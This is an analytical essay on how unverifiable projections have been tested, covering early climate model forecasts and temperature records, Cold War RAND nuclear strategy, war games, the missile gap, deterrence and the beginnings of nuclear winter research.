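Governments signed the United Nations climate convention in June 1992 on the basis of projections, before there was a consensus that human activity was already changing the climate. Two years earlier, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, had thought that unequivocal detection of a human effect was probably a decade or more away. It did not conclude until its 1995 report that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence". The convention was a general promise to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it did not bind any government to a fixed cut, and fossil-fuel companies worked to delay such limits.

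Hansen was probably right about the warming, but his figure of 99 per cent seems too confident for the evidence available in 1988. *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018), from the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, compared observed temperatures with simulations containing only natural influences. Temperatures had been outside the simulated natural range since about 1978, which supports Hansen. However, the simulations came from a later model at Hansen's own institute, and the post concedes that estimates of natural variability were poorer in 1988.

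A more serious objection comes from the economist McKitrick (2020), a long-standing critic of the IPCC, who cites evidence that slow natural swings in the oceans contributed to the warming between the late 1970s and 2008. A model that attributes all of that warming to carbon dioxide will exaggerate the gas's effect. This objection bears on the size of the human share in those decades, but it is much less plausible as an explanation of the whole warming, which has now lasted half a century. In 2021 the IPCC called the human influence unequivocal.

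### How scientists make a temperature record

No instrument measures the temperature of the whole planet. In *A Vast Machine* (2010), the historian of science Paul Edwards described how researchers calculate a global temperature from millions of scattered readings, and argued that everything we know about climate change depends on models of some kind. He distinguished simulation models, which calculate how the climate behaves, from data models, which adjust and combine measurements. Reanalysis models, which reconstruct past weather by combining old observations with a simulation, fall between the two.

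Suppose a weather station moves from a town centre to an airfield where the air is 1 °C cooler. Its raw readings will suddenly drop by 1 °C. Analysts compare the station with its neighbours, find no drop there, and adjust the earlier or later readings to remove the drop. They might get the adjustment slightly wrong, but without it the move would look like a change in climate.

Gaps in station coverage pose a similar problem. If stations cover 90 per cent of the globe and show an average warming of 0.5 °C, while the missing 10 per cent, in the Arctic, has warmed by 2 °C, the true average is 0.65 °C. An analyst who ignores the Arctic will report 0.5 °C, in effect assuming that the Arctic warmed as much as the rest of the globe. Interpolating from the nearest stations is usually better.

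Different choices give somewhat different temperature records. In 2007 RealClimate compared two NASA series for the years from 1984 to 2006. One used weather stations, mostly on land, and showed warming of 0.24 °C per decade. The other added sea-surface temperatures and showed 0.21 °C. The first was probably too high because land warms faster than the sea, and the second may have been too low because the air above the sea should warm slightly faster than the water. Brunner (2026), who used ten reference datasets to judge climate models, wrote that the datasets are not equally good estimates of an unknown true state, and that some contain bugs in certain regions or periods.

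The temperature record is still a measurement. It starts from readings taken at the time, and the usual adjustments for station moves and gaps do not depend on any assumption about the effect of carbon dioxide. The same methods would have produced a flat line if the planet had not warmed. Analysts can also withhold the readings from some stations, estimate them from the others, and measure the error, which they cannot yet do for projections of the year 2100. A sceptic may well find a bad adjustment, but would still have to show that correcting it changes the global trend by enough to matter.

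### Hausfather's test of seventeen projections

By the late 2010s enough time had passed to check the early forecasts of warming. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, scored 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Fourteen came from 11 papers, published before the early 1990s, that gave both a future temperature series and the carbon dioxide levels behind it. The other three were the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. The study also covers the 2007 IPCC projection but leaves it out of the main count because ten years of data were too few.

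They first compared the projected warming per decade with five observed temperature series, from each projection's publication until 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. This comparison mixes errors in the physics with errors in the assumed emissions. A modeller who understands the physics can still project too much warming if people emit less than expected.

The second test tries to separate them. *Radiative forcing* is the energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the planet's energy balance. Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the increase in forcing, first for each projection and then for the observations. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two ratios included zero.

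| Test | Consistent | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 of 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming relative to forcing | 14 of 17 | 2 | 1 |

These are good results, especially for the models of the early 1970s, which went against the temperature trend of the time. John Sawyer, a British meteorologist, projected in 1972 that the world would warm by 0.6 °C by 2000, and it warmed by about 0.5 °C. The IPCC later used the comparison in its assessment and extended the temperatures to 2020.

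But a projection can be "consistent" with observations without being accurate, because uncertain observations make the test easier to pass. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests. Correcting for forcing brought four more projections within the margin of error but did not raise the average score, probably in part because estimates of the real forcing are imprecise.

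Some of the early models were also right partly by luck. They left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and ignored the time the deep ocean takes to warm, which made the response too large. Gavin Schmidt (2019), a co-author of the study, writes in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* that a 1970 projection by Murray Mitchell got the temperature about right because two such errors cancelled. Schmidt adds that Sawyer's success was somewhat fortuitous too.

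The 17 projections are also not really separate trials, since three came from Hansen's 1988 paper and two from a 1981 paper of his. The test covers only global average surface temperature, so a model could pass it and still be wrong about rainfall or the climate of a particular country.

### Working through Hansen's scenario B

The 1988 projections best show how the correction works. Hansen and his co-authors used three scenarios for future greenhouse gases: rapid growth (A), sharp cuts (C), and an intermediate path (B) that they called perhaps the most plausible. Projected warming under scenario B was about 0.28 °C per decade, which Hausfather and colleagues estimated was around 54 per cent too high.

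Their correction uses the *transient climate response*, the warming reached at the moment when carbon dioxide has doubled after a gradual rise. It is lower than the equilibrium sensitivity because the oceans have not caught up. They estimated it as

implied response = 3.7 × (warming ÷ increase in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. For a forcing that grows by about 0.55 watts per square metre per decade, scenario B gives 3.7 × 0.28 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.9 °C. McKitrick also arrived at 1.9 °C for scenario B, with a different statistical method.

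The comparison with observations depends only on ratios, not on the exact forcing. Scenario B had 1.54 times the observed warming and 1.27 times the observed growth in forcing, so its implied response was 1.54 ÷ 1.27, or about 1.21, times the observed one. Correcting for forcing thus removes a little over half of the error and leaves the model about 21 per cent too sensitive. If the model's response was 1.9 °C, the observed response was about 1.6 °C. Hausfather and colleagues count this as consistent because the remaining gap lies within the uncertainty. RealClimate likewise suggested that Hansen's model, with an equilibrium sensitivity of 4.2 °C, would have done better with about 3.6 °C.

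The size of the overestimate depends on the temperature record used. One of the five series, by Cowtan and Way, shows warming of 0.20 °C per decade since 1988. Compared with that series, scenario B overestimated warming by only 40 per cent, or about 10 per cent after correction.

Much of the excess forcing came from CFCs and methane. Hansen's group had designed the scenarios in 1983, before the Montreal Protocol, and assumed that CFCs would keep growing. The treaty that protected the ozone layer therefore helped make a warming forecast too high. This was a mild case of the prevention problem, and scientists could correct for it because they kept measuring the gases. CFCs mattered even more in scenario A. Climate Audit's *Hansen 1988* (2008) calculated that they eventually contributed nearly twice as much warming influence as carbon dioxide, which the original paper had not made clear. Hansen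 had described scenario A to the Senate as "business as usual", and critics reasonably object that this was a poor label for an upper limit.

The result of a forecast check also depends on how many years of data are available. In RealClimate's 2007 check, scenarios B and C both had trends of 0.24 °C per decade, exactly matching one of the NASA series, although C assumed far less forcing. Two decades of noisy data were not enough to distinguish the two scenarios. By the 2018 check, with eleven more years of data, scenario B was clearly too warm.

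McKitrick disputes the whole exercise because the eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world soon after the test period began and El Niño events warmed it in some later years, making the raw trend steeper than it would otherwise have been. After filtering both out, he gets an observed trend of 0.15 °C per decade, about half of scenario B's. That would leave scenario B nearly 50 per cent too warm even after the correction for forcing. The filter is reasonable for the observations, but scenario B also contained invented eruptions, including one in 2015 that *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018), another critical analysis, proposes removing, and a fair comparison has to treat the observations and the scenario in the same way.

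McKitrick's other objection is that forcing drifts upwards in a way that can make a regression of temperature on it look more precise than it is. He therefore related yearly changes in temperature to yearly changes in forcing. The resulting ranges for the observed response were so wide that they included zero, negative values and implausibly high ones. He concluded that the series were too short to provide any useful information about the response. If he is right, the second test is much weaker than it looks, but his method can't show that the models were too sensitive. The first test does not depend on that regression, and 10 of the 17 projections passed it.

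### What remains projected

The successful forecasts concerned a fairly smooth rise in average temperature. Some of the most alarming warnings about climate change concern *tipping points*, thresholds beyond which a change keeps itself going. As an ice sheet melts, for instance, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Scientists have measured the loss of ice and found traces of past collapses, but nobody has observed a major ice sheet pass such a threshold. Hausfather's test is little evidence either way about tipping points, because it assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing, and that might stop being true if one is crossed.

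Evidence from ancient climates can help estimate warming, but estimates still differ widely. Hansen, Russell and colleagues (2022) inferred from the ice ages that the planet warms by 1.2 °C for each watt per square metre of forcing. With Hausfather's figure of 3.7 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide, that implies about 4.4 °C of warming, near the top of Charney's range and above the 2.5 to 4 °C that the IPCC considered likely in 2021. Including slow changes in ice sheets and trace gases, Hansen and colleagues calculated that today's greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by 10 °C, or 8 °C if today's air pollution kept reflecting sunlight. They also said existing ice-sheet models respond unrealistically slowly. The projected warming would take far longer than a century to complete, so no one alive now will be able to check the figure.

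Estimates of economic damage are weaker still. Economists can study how hot years affected harvests and incomes, but all of their data come from a world not much more than 1 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Take two invented formulas for the share of income lost at a warming of *T* degrees:

- 0.25 × *T*² per cent
- 0.2 × *T*² + 0.05 × *T*⁴ per cent

Both formulas give a loss of 0.25 per cent at 1 °C. At 1.5 °C they differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to detect, so economists could not use real economic data to choose between them. At 5 °C, however, the first gives a loss of about 6 per cent and the second 36 per cent. Errors in the data can also be large. In December 2025 the journal *Nature* retracted a prominent estimate of future losses after critics showed that faulty figures for one country, Uzbekistan, had greatly inflated the global result.

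Critics also think researchers have focused on scenarios with too much warming. McKitrick complains that for thirty years actual emissions followed the bottom of the IPCC's range, while many papers presented a very high scenario, RCP8.5, as business as usual. He is right about the label, and many climate researchers now hold a similar view of the scenario. *Certainties and Uncertainties*, a newsletter by one such researcher, says the best estimates of warming by 2100 have fallen substantially, mainly because renewable energy has improved. But it argues that modellers should still simulate very warm worlds, either by keeping RCP8.5 or by running milder scenarios further into the future, because economists need those simulations to estimate the cost of high warming and temperatures may keep rising after 2100. This seems a sensible use of an unlikely scenario, provided nobody quotes the resulting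 damage as a forecast for 2100.

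## Nuclear strategists and the war that was never fought

Economists who estimate the damage from 5 °C of warming can start from harvests and incomes at 1 °C. The strategists who advised the American government on nuclear war had two bombed cities and many weapons tests as evidence. But Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* points out that only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, and that no other country had any at the time. Nobody has observed how two governments behave when each can destroy the other's cities, which is the main subject of nuclear strategy.

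### Why civilians thought they knew as much as generals

Many of the best-known strategists worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that did most of its early work for the US Air Force. They were mathematicians, economists, physicists and political scientists, and few had ever commanded troops. Li (2016) notes that Robert McNamara hired many of them when he became secretary of defense in 1961. One was Alain Enthoven, an economist of about 30 who went on to run the Pentagon's systems analysis office. In a much-repeated story, Enthoven told a general who had pulled rank in an argument about nuclear plans that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general.

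Enthoven's reply was true, but it only cancelled the general's advantage. Officers also knew things that any nuclear plan depended on, such as how quickly a crew could get a bomber off the ground at night. The civilians still had to show that calculation and simulation could make up for the missing experience.

Some of their claims were easier to check than others. *Military Vs. Civilian* (Enthoven, 2024), a reply to a colonel's criticism, defends two decisions from those years. The first was to cancel the F-105 fighter and buy the F-4, which Enthoven said experience had vindicated and many Air Force pilots had privately supported. The second was to adopt "controlled response", a doctrine for fighting nuclear war that the civilians developed to replace what he called an "uncontrolled spasm response". Pilots could judge the first decision by comparing aircraft they had flown, but nobody could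 say from experience whether a nuclear war would stay under control.

### The bomber-basing study

The civilians' favourite method was systems analysis, which compares whole ways of doing a job by what each would cost and achieve. The model example was a study of how to select and use strategic air bases, by Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, and his colleagues. The Air Staff put the question to RAND in 1951, and General Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, had the work speeded up the next year, according to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956). *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) is the full version of the study.

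The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which would have carried out a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, was due to have about 1,600 B-47 bombers and reconnaissance aircraft by 1956. A B-47 could strike a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return, but the nearest bases in the United States were 3,300 miles from Soviet industry. SAC had therefore planned to keep the bombers on 30 bases at home and move them to about 70 bases overseas when war began.

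Wohlstetter and colleagues looked at four distances: from a base to its targets, to good entry points through Soviet air defences, to its source of supplies, and to the places from which the Soviet Union could attack it. The first and last pull in opposite directions, because a base within easy reach of its targets is usually within easy reach of the enemy too. They then compared four ways of using the same bombers:

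- fighting from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union;
- fighting from overseas bases further back;
- fighting from the United States, with tankers refuelling the bombers in the air;
- fighting from the United States, with short stops at overseas bases to refuel.

For each system they worked out the cost of destroying a given set of Soviet industrial targets, including bombers lost in the air and on the ground. They knew some of the inputs well, such as the price of an aircraft and the fuel it burned. From what they knew about blast, they estimated that a 40-kiloton bomb, dropped with ordinary accuracy, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft exposed on most bases. But they did not reliably know how many bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956 or how many it would use against SAC, so they tried a range of numbers.

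Refuelling bombers from tankers was far more expensive than refuelling them at ground bases. Extending the B-47's reach to 3,600 nautical miles with tankers tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 multiplied the cost by ten. A refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing of bombers. In a campaign to destroy 80 per cent of the targets, refuelling in the air cost 3.2 times as much as refuelling on the ground.

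The forward bases cost less than the air-refuelled system when the assumed Soviet attack was light, but about the same when it grew from 30 bombs to 120. The bases further back did worst, since the bombers there needed extra fuel and were still easy to hit. Bombers that used bases near Soviet territory only to refuel would spend two or three hours on the ground, so most of the runways would probably be empty during a Soviet attack.

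The number of bombers that would survive an attack mattered, not the number bought. Extra radar, fighters and shelters at the overseas bases raised the cost of each bomber by 30 per cent but lowered the cost of each *surviving* bomber by 35 per cent. Since the cost per survivor is the cost per bomber divided by the share that survive, these figures imply that the share doubled (1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65). Even with these defences, operating bombers from the overseas bases was worse than only refuelling them there.

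Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases for refuelling. But the bombers were vulnerable at home too. A mass attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 force if there was too little warning, compared with less than 20 per cent if crews had time to fly the aircraft away. Wohlstetter's team proposed better radar and an automatic order to evacuate whenever the pattern of unidentified aircraft looked abnormal. The trigger could be sensitive enough to cause two or three false alarms a year, which would give the crews practice.

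In the study, Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the Air Force's existing programme already had many elements of the system they preferred and was moving closer to it. Admirers often claim more, citing the study as a case of civilians rescuing the Air Force from its own plan. It is therefore hard to tell how much the study changed the programme, though RAND briefed it widely in the Air Force. It certainly changed how strategists thought. The journalist Fred Kaplan, quoted in a note in *The emergence of cooperation*, wrote that vulnerability became a "virtual obsession" at RAND. Enthoven later told American Heritage that his side came to prefer missiles in submarines and concrete silos because enough of them could survive a surprise attack. He said his side opposed the Air Force's new B-70 bomber partly because it was so vulnerable on the ground.

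The study shows how far evidence about components can support a projection. Refuelling on the ground remained the best option across a wide range of Soviet attacks, so a reader could accept the ranking without knowing the true size of the threat. But the ranking did not show whether the Soviet Union was at all likely to attack. RAND addressed that question in 1956 by recalling Pearl Harbor. In November 1941 American officers thought an attack was too risky for Japan, while Japanese planners debated whether their chances were 60–40 or 40–60, then went ahead. The example is a good reason not to count on an enemy's caution, but it is hardly evidence about Soviet leaders. The historian Ron Robin, cited in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021), concluded that Wohlstetter had never really believed such a catastrophe was probable.

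The advice could still be honest. RAND's 1956 programme of some fifty protective measures would have cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on Strategic Air Command and its defence. People sensibly pay that much to insure against things they don't expect to happen.

### Two games with opposite endings

Systems analysts could calculate the damage a bomb would do to a parked aircraft, but they could not calculate how a president would respond, so RAND used games to study such questions. Olaf Helmer, a mathematician at RAND, described war-gaming as "a substitute for experimentation", since a real experiment would mean bombing armies and factories. In *The Worlds of Herman Kahn* (2005), the historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi argues that simulation also became a substitute for experience. An officer's experience of the Second World War seemed a poor guide to nuclear war, so time spent in simulated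 wars could count as a kind of training, and a civilian could get as much of it as a general. This helps explain the confidence behind Enthoven's remark.

Emery describes two rival games that RAND staff built in the mid-1950s, both called the Cold War Game. In the first, built by mathematicians, players jointly managed 19 countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities, and could trade, form alliances, organise sabotage or go to war. Fixed rules determined the results. For instance, a first hydrogen-bomb attack destroyed 50 per cent of a country's capital and 30 per cent of its population. Helmer wanted a player to act as "something like an analogue computer", turning the situation on the board into a decision, so that the game could predict the results of a strategy.

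RAND's social scientists thought this was absurd and designed their own game. Specialists on each region played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries, and could do anything that referees considered plausible. A separate group playing "Nature" added deaths, famines, riots and inventions that no government controlled. RAND ran the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and three senior diplomats joined the last round, which took up most of the players' time for a month.

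In one run of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied both countries. The final run ended in atomic war after about two simulated years. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the social scientists' games. One participant, W. P. Davison, remembered "a sense of crushing responsibility" and noticed that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the officials they had criticised.

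Emery attributes the difference to realism, which engaged the players' emotions and through them their moral judgment. That may be right, but the two games can't establish it, because they differed in players, rules, secrecy and purpose, and there were only a handful of runs. Emery admits it is uncertain why the mathematicians were so quick to launch. The other result is also partly circular. Most of the social scientists' teams had orders to do what they thought their governments would really do, so a specialist who believed that Soviet leaders were careful would have played them carefully, whether or not that belief was correct.

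Later evidence supports the finding that experienced people hesitate. Davison took the social scientists' design to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The political scientist Reid Pauly has studied 26 games that officials, officers and strategists played in that tradition between 1958 and 1972. Nuclear weapons were used in only two. But the players seldom made moral arguments. They worried about retaliation, practicality and their country's reputation, all of which could weigh differently in a real war that was going badly.

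RAND warned in 1956 that official war games could mislead. In some of the most senior games, the Soviet attack devastated the United States but always left enough bombers to retaliate on the same scale, which reassured everyone. The designers' assumptions had produced this result. RAND objected that they had fixed the amount of warning in advance and sent the attackers straight into American defences, when a sensible enemy would fly around them.

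Games about smaller wars could sometimes be checked against real events. According to Nautilus, after Congress authorised force against North Vietnam in August 1964, American officials played out the next six months in South-East Asia. They ruled out a nuclear attack, and their teams got stuck in a war with no plausible route to victory and a political crisis at home. The government went ahead despite this warning, and within a few years anyone could compare the game's outcome with the actual war.

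### An experiment with 425 games

Modern researchers have tried to fix the weaknesses of the old war games with quantitative methods and random assignment. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) examined whether small or specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Some strategists think such weapons deter attacks because a threat to use them is believable. Others think they tempt leaders into nuclear use they would otherwise avoid.

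Researchers built an online game in which three players represented invented countries called Green, Purple and Orange. Over five rounds the players competed for points by building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. Only Green and Purple had nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six spaces on the map. In the other 216 games they also had low-yield weapons, which destroyed one space, and weapons that disabled infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

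The extra weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by about 2 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. This doesn't show that the effect is small, because the 95 per cent interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from odds about a third lower to odds more than 50 per cent higher. Without the final round, when players could attack without fear of reprisal, the estimated increase is 24 per cent, but that is not statistically significant either.

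Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people, giving them a written crisis and asking what they would advise their leader to do. Here the extra weapons more than tripled the odds of recommending nuclear use, a clearly significant effect. They also roughly halved the odds of recommending a high-yield weapon, which suggests that people treated the smaller weapons partly as a substitute. Reddie and Goldblum found limited support for the view that these weapons make nuclear use more likely. Nearly all of that support comes from the survey.

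Ordinarily, a researcher with two conflicting methods would check which one better matched the real record. Reddie and Goldblum say they needed a new method because they lacked such a record. The survey was a way to compare one artificial setting with another, and no outside evidence shows which is closer to a real crisis.

The overall rate of nuclear use is a more serious worry. The published coefficients imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of the experiment's games, and in over 60 per cent even without the last round. In Pauly's games the figure was 2 in 26, or 8 per cent. The experiment's players were largely people playing for points in a web browser, while Pauly's were officials and specialists acting out a crisis for days. The experiment may still be useful for comparing arsenals, since the same kind of people played with each one. But a method that can produce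 a rate of 8 or 73 per cent, depending on the players and the rules, is a poor guide to how likely nuclear use is in the real world.

### The missile gap

Strategists also made forecasts about weapons, some of which could be checked. Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that the Soviet Union might have intercontinental missiles by the end of the 1950s. They said the defences that they and others had recommended for the bombers would be entirely ineffective against these missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. In 1956 RAND expected the missiles by 1960 or 1961. These dates were about right. The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile successfully in August 1957 and had a few in service by about 1960.

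After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies, politicians and outside experts wrongly warned of a "missile gap" in which Soviet missiles would far outnumber American ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. That August, the United States recovered its first photographs from a spy satellite. Over the following year, the photographs and other intelligence brought the estimates down.

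| US intelligence estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | About 500 by the early 1960s |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| Actual number in September 1961, as now known | About 4 |

The 1957 figure was too high by a factor of about 100. It was an estimate of what Soviet factories could build, but the Soviet leadership chose to build very few of its clumsy first missiles and wait for better ones. The prevention problem does not explain the error, because the Soviet Union made that choice before most of the new American missiles existed.

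The correction also affects the basing studies, because a force of four missiles could not have destroyed bombers on 30 bases, however vulnerable the bombers were. RAND was careful to assume no more Soviet strength than the intelligence agencies did, and usually assumed less. This is sound practice, but it gives little protection against errors as large as the agencies made.

Satellites exposed this error within four years, but they could not have shown whether strategists were equally wrong about how a limited nuclear war would spread. The correction did not reverse the policy. Kennedy's government knew by late 1961 that the gap favoured the United States, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

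### The fires that planners left out

Even where good evidence existed, planners did not always use it. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden of Stanford University examined why the American government spent decades predicting the damage from nuclear weapons by blast alone. Using their standard methods, planners counted only the buildings that a shock wave would knock down and left out fire damage, even though fire had burned out the centre of Hiroshima and ordinary incendiary bombs had done the same to Tokyo and Hamburg.

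Planners usually said they left fire out because it was too unpredictable, depending on the weather, what a city is made of and where the first flames catch. Eden traces the omission to the habits of the organisations involved. During the Second World War, American air planners hoped to hit particular factories with high explosive, so they collected data on blast, hired engineers who understood it, and wrote their manuals accordingly. Fire research got less money and remained less certain, and then seemed too uncertain to use. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small group around the physicist Harold Brode worked out how to predict mass fires from large weapons about as reliably as blast, but the planners did not adopt the method.

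The effect could be large, because area grows with the square of distance. Suppose blast destroys everything within 5 kilometres of an explosion and fire destroys everything within 8. The burned area is then (8 ÷ 5)², or about 2.6, times the blasted area. This kind of difference in area is why the casualty models mentioned earlier gave up to four times as many deaths from mass fires as from blast. A planner who counts only blast will expect too few deaths and may assign more than twice as many weapons to a large city as necessary. Leaving fire out of the calculations also made it easy to overlook the smoke that fires would produce.

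Omitting fire damage mattered less for some targets. Fire will not destroy a missile in a concrete silo, and a planner who must be certain of destroying a factory has some reason to count only the most predictable effect. But this justifies the figures only as a minimum, and officials who read them as the expected result would have been badly misinformed. Better data alone would not have corrected this error, since evidence of fire damage was available from the beginning.

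### Why decades of peace do not confirm deterrence

The strategists' central claim was that a country can prevent a nuclear attack if enough of its own weapons would survive to retaliate. No nuclear war has followed, but this is weaker evidence for the theory than people often assume.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so by 2026 the world had spent 77 years with at least two nuclear powers. If the chance of nuclear war had been 3 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been only about 10 per cent, so we can be fairly confident that the average risk was lower. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 77 years is 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is 93 per cent. The outcome we observed is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower of these two risks, although the higher is ten times as great. Scouras (2021) points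 out in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that even a small constant risk makes war nearly certain over a long enough period.

Even if we knew how likely nuclear war was, we would still not know why it never happened. The Soviet Union may have wanted to attack and been stopped by the threat of retaliation, or it may never have wanted to. Leaders may have held back out of moral revulsion, or everyone may have been lucky. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, remarks that historians with millions of documents still disagree about what caused the First World War, and that explaining a war that did not happen is harder. He reports that more than one prominent scholar has told him we already know all we need to about how deterrence works.

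RAND warned in 1956 that, without drastic changes, the United States would have no adequate basis for deterrence by 1960 or 1961. No attack came, but that doesn't show whether the warning was right. SAC put many of its bombers on alert in those years, which may have prevented an attack. The Soviet Union also had far fewer missiles than Americans feared, and it may not have wanted to attack even a vulnerable opponent.

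Near misses are the most obvious precursors, and people disagree about those too. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Scouras recounts that its captain reportedly ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and that another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The story became public only in 2002. A pessimist can conclude that peace once depended on one man's temperament, while an optimist can answer that Soviet procedure required three officers to agree for this reason, and that the safeguard worked. Strategists spent the Cold War preoccupied with a deliberate surprise attack, but Scouras judges that accidents and misunderstandings were arguably more likely to lead to nuclear use.

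Some narrower claims about deterrence can be tested, such as the claim that nuclear weapons reliably prevent conventional attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when many people already believed it had nuclear weapons, and Pakistan sent troops across the line of control into India's part of Kashmir in 1999. These cases count against the strongest versions of the theory, but they don't settle whether the threat of retaliation deters an all-out nuclear attack, because nobody has attempted one against a country that could respond with nuclear weapons.

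### Adler and Kuklick on what the experts changed

Nobody could show that the strategists were right, and scholars disagree about how much influence the strategists had. *The emergence of cooperation* argues that they had a great deal. In it, Adler traces an idea from American experts to the American government, then to the Soviet Union, and finally into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles.

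The idea was that defending one's own people could make war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a defence that can stop 100. The defence is nearly useless against a full attack, since 900 missiles get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys all but 100 of the other side's missiles, the defence can stop the rest. The other country can see this, and may fire first in a crisis to avoid losing its missiles. Both countries are therefore safer if neither builds the defence.

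Governments and armed forces did not naturally think this way. Most senior American officers found such theories odd, according to one of Adler's notes. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, argued for missile defences when he met President Johnson in 1967, but five years later his government signed a treaty limiting them. Some experts had themselves changed their minds because of projections. Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, directed the staff of a 1957 government study of civil and military defence, and its conclusions convinced him that no feasible effort could protect Americans in a global nuclear war.

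Missile defences were also expensive and worked badly, which gave both governments a reason to limit them whatever the experts said. Adler's case is still fairly strong, because the argument was written down years before the treaty, few people outside the community held it at first, and the American government based its negotiating position on it.

The historian Bruce Kuklick takes nearly the opposite view in *Blind Oracles* (2006). He argues that politicians made the important decisions for political reasons, and that strategists mostly supplied the language that justified them. On this account, the experts had offices, contracts and presidents' attention, but seldom changed what presidents did.

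Gavin offers evidence for something similar. In 1962 McNamara announced a strategy of "flexible response", which drew on the strategists' ideas and called for larger conventional forces in Europe and nuclear options short of an all-out attack. But the archives show that he was also pressing to bring large numbers of American troops home, largely because keeping them abroad cost too many dollars. The main nuclear war plan hardly became more flexible either. When James Schlesinger examined it as secretary of defense in the 1970s, he was stunned to find the rigid, massive attack that Kennedy's government had supposedly abandoned. In Gavin's view, much of the real purpose of flexible response was to reassure West Germany so that it would not want its own nuclear weapons.

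However, Gavin also describes outside advisers who changed policy. After China tested a bomb in 1964, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's former deputy, how to respond. Most officials had assumed that the United States could do little to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and the secretary of state had even suggested giving them to friendly countries such as India and Japan. The committee recommended making non-proliferation a much higher priority. Johnson took up the advice himself, and it prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The committee feared a world of many nuclear powers, a harm as hypothetical as anything RAND had studied.

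Adler and Kuklick are writing partly about different decisions. Adler follows a treaty, which required an agreed theory of what made both sides safer, and only the strategists could supply one. Kuklick writes mainly about war and foreign policy, where presidents had voters, allies and budgets to think about and already knew roughly what they wanted. The record on the war plans fits Kuklick better. McNamara could adopt the strategists' doctrine in a speech, but the target lists changed only if someone kept pressing the military to rewrite them, and for more than a decade nobody did so with much success.

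## Nuclear winter and the limits of simulation

Planners who left fire out of their damage estimates had no reason to consider where the smoke would go. Hardly anyone else considered it until 1982, when the Swedish journal *Ambio* invited the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about nuclear war and the atmosphere. Crutzen and a colleague, John Birks, started with the ozone layer and found that the smaller warheads of the day would do it little harm. They then happened to think of smoke, and quick calculations suggested that it could absorb enough sunlight to cause "twilight at noon", as Martin recounts in *Nuclear winter* (1988).

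A year later five American scientists calculated how the smoke would affect temperatures and called the result nuclear winter. Fires in bombed cities would send soot into the stratosphere, the stable air above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. The soot would absorb sunlight but let heat escape from the ground, so the surface would cool and harvests would fail in countries far from the war. *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that the Pentagon's nuclear experts admitted with chagrin that they had never considered this possibility.

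### The 1983 study and its successors

The study is known as TTAPS, from the surname initials of Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan. In its main scenario, the United States and the Soviet Union exploded 5,000 megatons. The model calculated the temperature at each height in a single column of air from the sunlight coming in and the heat going out. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review of four decades of research, gives the result as land temperatures of about −20 °C a month after the war, more than 30 °C below the usual average. In the model, temperatures stayed below normal for 300 days.

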